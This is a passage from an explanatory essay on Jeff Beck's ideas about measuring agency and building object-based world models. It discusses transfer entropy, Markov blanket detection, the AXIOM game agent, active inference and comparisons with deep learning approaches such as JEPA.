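Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the probability that the model assigns to all the observations. Over a million moves, the penalty is about 553 for a 40-parameter planner and about 69,000 for a mapping with 5,000 parameters. If both predict equally well, the planner scores far better. But the mapping scores as well as the planner if its probabilities for the moves actually made are typically just 3.5% higher. People do not play exactly like a tree search either,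 so with enough data this method might classify a person as merely a complicated mapping.

Beck would rather measure agency by degree than set a threshold, and he proposes something like transfer entropy. This is the amount by which a system's past inputs reduce the uncertainty about its next action, beyond what its own past actions already reveal:

transfer entropy = H(next action | past actions) − H(next action | past actions and past inputs)

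H is uncertainty in bits. If a heater's history leaves an even chance that it will be on or off next, and the thermostat reading determines which, the transfer entropy is one bit. Beck would use such a measure to estimate how far back a system's inputs still affect it and how much its behaviour depends on context. He admits that it measures the sophistication of a policy and cannot show planning. For example, a machine that announces the results of coin flips an hour late scores one bit per flip over a long time scale, though it only waits and does no planning.

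Beck also said that an agent "absolutely" has to be physical, which seems to complicate this account. When Scarfe asked whether a high-fidelity computer simulation of Beck would be an agent, Beck said no, because a computer model might predict perfectly what an agent would do without being one. Yet he also said that if someone put the same simulation in his body, he would have to call it an agent. Moments later he complained that philosophers want clear lines, whereas in his world everything has an error bar.

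A computer running a simulated brain is already a physical thing that uses electricity and gives off heat. A body would connect the simulation to the world, so that it could sense things and change them. If Beck means that the simulation needs this connection, his condition fits the rest of his view, because connections come in degrees. A person who can move only one eyelid still acts on the world, though much less than a person who can walk. If he means that a simulation outside a body can never count, he is drawing the kind of line he objects to.

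By these standards, a present-day LLM agent has much more agency than a rock. A coding agent, for example, is a language model in a loop. The model reads a task and writes a command, a program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. A detail in the instructions can change what the agent does hours later, so its transfer entropy should be high. It has no body, but it can edit files and send messages. A user can often predict its next step by asking what would make a failing test pass, which is far simpler than listing a response to every possible text. Under Beck's simplicity rule, that is a reason to call it an agent.

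Whether it really plans is less certain. Coding agents often write out several options and compare them before acting, but de Haan and colleagues note that reasoning models do not always write down the reasoning they used.

### Looking for plans inside the network

Beck would probably resist calling such a system an agent. He told Machine Learning Street Talk in December that "we know" these algorithms can only predict, so we don't believe they have intentions. He credits Scarfe with beliefs and intentions, but says this may be because he doesn't know how Scarfe works.

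This is hard to reconcile with Beck's own argument about black boxes. A developer who trains a network to predict text knows what the network has become good at, but that does not reveal how the network does it. By his reasoning, finding that out requires examining the network's internals.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The model evidently picked an ending early and wrote towards it.

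This is a modest kind of planning. The model had more than one ending available, but the experiment did not show it working out where each would lead and comparing the results, which Beck requires of an agent. Not all models do even this much. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised on the same rhyming task. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Training it to follow instructions refined planning already present in the base model, which had learned only to predict text.

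So prediction and planning are not alternatives, as Beck's remark implies. People plan much of what they write, so a network that works out early where a line is heading will predict the words that follow more accurately. Reward training should strengthen this tendency in models that solve long problems, because the reward comes only at the end and favours early steps that help solve the problem. Researchers can use the first of Beck's methods to investigate how far ahead such a model looks and how many alternatives it compares.

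## The object-based causal models he wants to add

Beck would rather build a world model from explicit parts than search a trained network for an implicit one. He explained this approach, which he calls "lots of little models", in the December 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk.

### Lots of little models

Beck would have his system learn a small model for each kind of object, instead of training one big network on an enormous amount of video. One book model, for example, would cover books of every size and colour. A system that studied the insides of houses would end up with thousands of these models.

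The models also have to work together. If the system learned a separate rule for every pair of kinds, 1,000 kinds of objects would need 499,500 rules, and the system could not predict anything about a pair it had never seen. Physics avoids this by describing all interactions in the same terms. In the Noumenal Labs white paper, Ramstead and colleagues point to forces in mechanical systems and fluxes, or rates of flow, in fluids and electrical circuits. Beck's system would learn a shared set of interaction types like these, and each object model would describe how its kind of object takes part in them.

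This is why he expects objects learned in different places to work in the same scene. Suppose the system learned about books in houses and about benches in parks. A 0.5 kg book presses down with a force of about 4.9 newtons, and park benches hold up people, who weigh several hundred newtons. The system can therefore predict that a bench will hold a book, even if it has never seen the two together. A single network trained on both sets of videos might get this right too, but nothing in its design guarantees that it can combine what it learned about books and benches.

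Beck compares the running system to a video game engine. A game has a long list of assets, such as forks and stools, each with a shape, a mass and rules for how it responds to forces. Beck's agent would look at a scene, load perhaps 10,000 small models relevant to it and ignore the rest. Programmers give a game engine its objects and forces, which Beck calls cheating, but his system would have to learn them from pixels.

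The system would also keep track of gaps in what it has learned. If it has only seen books sitting on shelves, it has learned that shelves hold books up, but not what happens when a bowling ball hits a book. Beck wants it to keep "error bars" on interactions that it has seen with other objects but not with this one. It could then make a rough prediction and correct it quickly.

The common language of forces works best for simple physical things. Ramstead and colleagues say that the "forces" become more complex as the objects do, and treat these forces as transfers of information. That description covers a dog running away from a vacuum cleaner, but it is too broad to be much help. No law predicts how a dog will react to an umbrella the way Newton's laws predict what any two billiard balls will do when they collide. For animals and people, the system may have to learn many pairs separately.

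### The cat in the warehouse

Beck illustrates the approach with a colleague's example. A robot manages a warehouse using models of forklifts, boxes and workers. When a cat walks in, none of these models predicts what the camera shows, so surprise rises sharply. In a case with invented numbers, if the models usually give a probability of 0.2 to what comes next but only one in a million to the cat, surprise rises from 1.6 to 13.8.

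The robot stops to avoid running over the cat. It sends a picture to a server with a huge bank of models, and the server returns seven or eight candidates, mostly different kinds of cat and perhaps a dog. The robot watches the animal for a while, compares the animal's behavior with each candidate's predictions, keeps the best model and sends the others back.

Bayes' rule can do the comparing. Suppose there are just three candidates, and the intruder jumps onto a shelf twice its own height. All the numbers here are invented:

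| Candidate | Prior | Probability of such a jump | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0800 | 90.7% |
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0080 | 9.1% |
| Cleaning robot | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.2% |

The calculation picks the best candidate even when all of them are bad. If a raccoon walked in and the bank had no raccoon model, the calculation might choose the cat model. The robot therefore has to keep measuring surprise after it has chosen a model. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2026 that a system facing something it cannot explain should create a new kind of object for it, much as the Dirichlet process starts a new group.

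A system may need to experiment as well as watch. Beck's other example is a robot that has never seen a beach ball. If it stops, it learns nothing, so he wants it to poke the ball, as a child would. He would run such experiments in simulation first, because the most informative one might be to kick the ball as hard as possible.

The warehouse robot can stay small because it carries only the models it needs. But someone still has to train the bank of models, and the server has to recognize a cat well enough to pick eight candidates from the bank. Recognition is a large part of the problem, and big neural networks are already good at it.

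### Learning after deployment

The cat is also Beck's example of continual learning, which he considers one of the most critical things missing from AI. He says companies spend millions of dollars training a model and then turn learning off when they deploy it.

This is broadly right about the weights of a typical language model, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, but less so about the whole system. A model can use new information in its prompt, and a coding agent can save notes to a file and read them the next day. These are imperfect substitutes, since a model may need a cue before it uses new structure in its prompt.

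Beck mentions an exception, test-time training, in which a system adjusts some of its weights for each new input. He calls it a great trick, but complains that developers usually train the network without these adjustments and switch them on only at deployment, so the network never learns to work with them. He adds that he is no expert and that researchers have probably dealt with the problem.

When a network learns about cats by changing weights it also uses for forklifts, it may get worse at forklifts, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. With separate models, adding a cat model doesn't change the forklift model. This protection is only partial, because all the objects share the same interaction types. If the robot drew the wrong conclusion about friction from a cat sliding across the floor, its predictions about boxes would get worse too.

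### How a program could find the objects

All of this requires a way to tell where one object ends and the next begins. Beck and Ramstead propose one in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, which defines an object by its Markov blanket, the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Take a flask of coffee. Anyone who knew the full history of the flask's wall would learn nothing more about the coffee from the temperature of the room. If z is the inside, s the surroundings and b the boundary:

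P(s, z | b) = P(s | b) × P(z | b)

Two objects count as the same type if their boundaries behave the same way, whatever is inside them. But almost anything has a Markov blanket, including an arbitrary stretch of an unlit fuse. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a preference for simplicity and look for the division of the system that gives the most compact description of its overall behavior.

Their program takes in measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature, fuel and oxidizer at each point along a fuse. At every moment, it labels each element as object, boundary or environment. It also infers a few latent variables that summarize each group, and these have to follow a fixed pattern of influence:

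next environment = f(environment, boundary)

next boundary = g(environment, boundary, object)

next object = h(boundary, object)

An element can change its label, so a flame can count as one object even though it burns different material from moment to moment. However, an element cannot pass from environment to object without first being part of the boundary. The program alternates between estimating the labels, the latent variables and the rules that connect them until the estimates settle. It outputs a label for every element at every moment, plus equations for how the object, boundary and environment change.

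Beck and Ramstead tried this on four simulated systems, running the program at least ten times on each and keeping the best-scoring run. In Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, the program usually labelled the moving balls as the object, the resting ones as the environment and the colliding ones as the boundary. On 200 simulated burning fuses, it labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, though some runs picked out the burned part of the fuse instead.

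The other two results are harder to interpret. The Lorenz attractor is a single point that loops chaotically around two centres. The program labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between, so it had found two phases of motion rather than a thing and its surroundings. In a simulated cell, the program could use up to 11 objects and found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. A biologist would probably count one membrane and one nucleus, each of which had changed. A warehouse robot that made the same mistake as the program might treat a forklift as a new object whenever its fork went up.

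The examples are tiny, and Beck and Ramstead say this version is not reliable for prediction. It assumes linear dynamics, so it treats any more complicated behaviour as noise, and without new data its labels soon drift towards guesswork. This is a serious limitation, because the warehouse robot has to choose between models by how well they predict.

Beck has since described an informal test on a simulated swimmer that deforms when it hits an obstacle and then recovers its shape. He says the method "more or less" captures how the swimmer loses and regains its identity. Noumenal Labs does not appear to have published a test of the full system, with its bank of models and its robot. According to its Capital Factory profile, the company collects training data by having people control robots remotely. Others often use such recordings to train robots to imitate people, an approach Beck wants to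 get away from, but the recordings could also show how objects behave.

### Active inference and deep learning

The proposal comes out of active inference, a framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to describe how brains and other systems perceive and act. An active inference agent has a generative model of its surroundings and chooses actions that should bring both reward and information. In simplified form, with w as the weight on information:

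value of an action = expected reward + w × expected information gain

The robot can learn whether the beach ball is heavy by poking it, though doing so may earn no reward. An agent that pursued only reward would have no direct reason to find out.

Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that the framework's supporters spent twenty years showing that it could describe almost anything, but never tackled a really big, hard problem. He said most of its models are small toys set in grid worlds. In his view, its supporters also wanted to be as Bayesian as possible, which made their methods difficult to scale until better approximations arrived.

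Some of those approximations come from deep learning, which Beck is happy to use where it fits. One favourite is the normalizing flow, a network that converts complicated data such as images into a simple bell-shaped distribution with probabilities that are easy to work with. He also likes energy-based models. These penalize errors in the output, as ordinary training does, but they also penalize internal states, and they search for the state with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a blurry photo of a kitchen could show a cup or a helmet. "Helmet" leaves an error of 2 but adds a penalty of 5 because helmets are rare in kitchens, for a total of 7. "Cup" leaves an error of 3 and adds a penalty of 1, for a total of 4, so the model chooses the cup. The penalty on internal states works much like a Bayesian prior. Beck also likes that LeCun's JEPA learns the compression and the prediction together.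 He says compressing first is risky because a standard method keeps whatever varies most, and in recordings of neurons the signals that hardly vary are sometimes the most important.

### A test on ten small games

The best evidence for the proposal comes from another company, VERSES. In *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025), its researchers built a game-playing agent that contains no neural network and works much as Beck recommends. AXIOM groups pixels into objects and sorts them into types by colour and shape. It learns a library of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing, that all the objects share. It then learns to predict which motion comes next from the player's action and the nearest other object. When nothing in its library fits, it adds a new entry, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant entries.

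Heins and colleagues gave AXIOM 10,000 steps to learn each of ten simple games and compared it with two strong deep learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without a model of the game, while DreamerV3 learns a world model inside a neural network. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games and tied with the better of its rivals in two. It led by a wide margin in some games, scoring 206 points in Hunt, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3, and 190 in Gold, where both rivals finished below zero. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

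The paper overstates AXIOM's results when it describes AXIOM as better than or on par with its rivals in every game. In Drive, AXIOM scored −49 against BBF's −37, and in Cross it scored −68 against DreamerV3's −27, though AXIOM's results in Cross varied a lot. The rivals also improved with more training, so the experiment shows that AXIOM learns quickly but doesn't show that it ends up better.

The games also suited AXIOM. Its developers designed them, using single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and seldom interact. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they built AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects by hand, and they leave harder settings such as Atari games and Minecraft to future work. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved. It recovered, but a child would hardly need to relearn how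 a ball bounces after its colour changed. VERSES is also not completely independent of Beck, since the paper cites his work on Markov blankets and thanks him for discussions.

One result seems to be evidence for object-based models and against active inference. Heins and colleagues also ran a version of AXIOM that pursued reward and ignored information gain. It had a higher average score than the full AXIOM in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small. Exploring loses points early on and might have raised scores in longer games. Within 10,000 steps, though, AXIOM evidently learned quickly because of how it represents the world, and seeking information usually didn't help.

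### Do the objects have to be built in?

AI has a long history of carefully designed systems losing to simpler ones with more computing power. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped until general methods based on search and learning overtook them. AXIOM's quick start on small games fits the early stage of this pattern.

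Beck wants to scale up structured models too, but with less built in than the older systems had. Programmers would assume only that the world contains objects and that they interact in a limited number of ways, without describing specific kinds of objects such as cats or forklifts. He defends other built-in assumptions on similar grounds, such as the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves. Assumptions this general have sometimes still worked in larger models. For example, the most successful vision networks for years used the same pattern detectors on every part of an image.

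But networks can also learn about objects without built-in knowledge of them. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on V-JEPA, a version of JEPA that Meta trained on video with no built-in assumptions about physics. Its equivalent of surprise rises when a video breaks the rules it has learned, such as when an object vanishes. According to The Decoder, 128 hours of video were enough for it to learn basic physical concepts. These findings support Beck's favorable view of JEPA but weaken his case for building in objects.

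*Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, a 2026 paper, describes a general model trained on raw video that generates several possible futures for the same scene. The method identifies objects by checking which parts move together across these futures. If a mug's handle always moves with the mug and not with the table, the method counts it as part of the mug. It achieved the best results so far on two tests of object understanding. NeuroAI Lab, which built the model, says it can also work out which objects are holding others up.

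This is close to Beck's own idea that a good division into objects is one that makes the world easier to predict, except that here the objects came out of a general predictor after training. Beck could still point out that the network has no separate mug model that an engineer could inspect or copy into another robot. A separate model would help someone who has to repair the robot or certify that it is safe, but that is a much weaker claim than that machines need explicit objects to understand the world.

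A large, direct comparison may not happen soon. IBM reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, more than 700 times as much as Noumenal Labs.

Beck's approach may have its best chance in robotics. In the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, Yilun Du, like Beck, says language is the wrong main basis for training robots, and he describes a model based on visual prediction. Many of its tasks so far take place in fairly static surroundings. Du says that in more dynamic ones, a robot will have to account for properties such as an object's weight. A camera can't measure weight directly, but a robot with an explicit model of a box could start with a rough estimate of its weight and correct it after one push.
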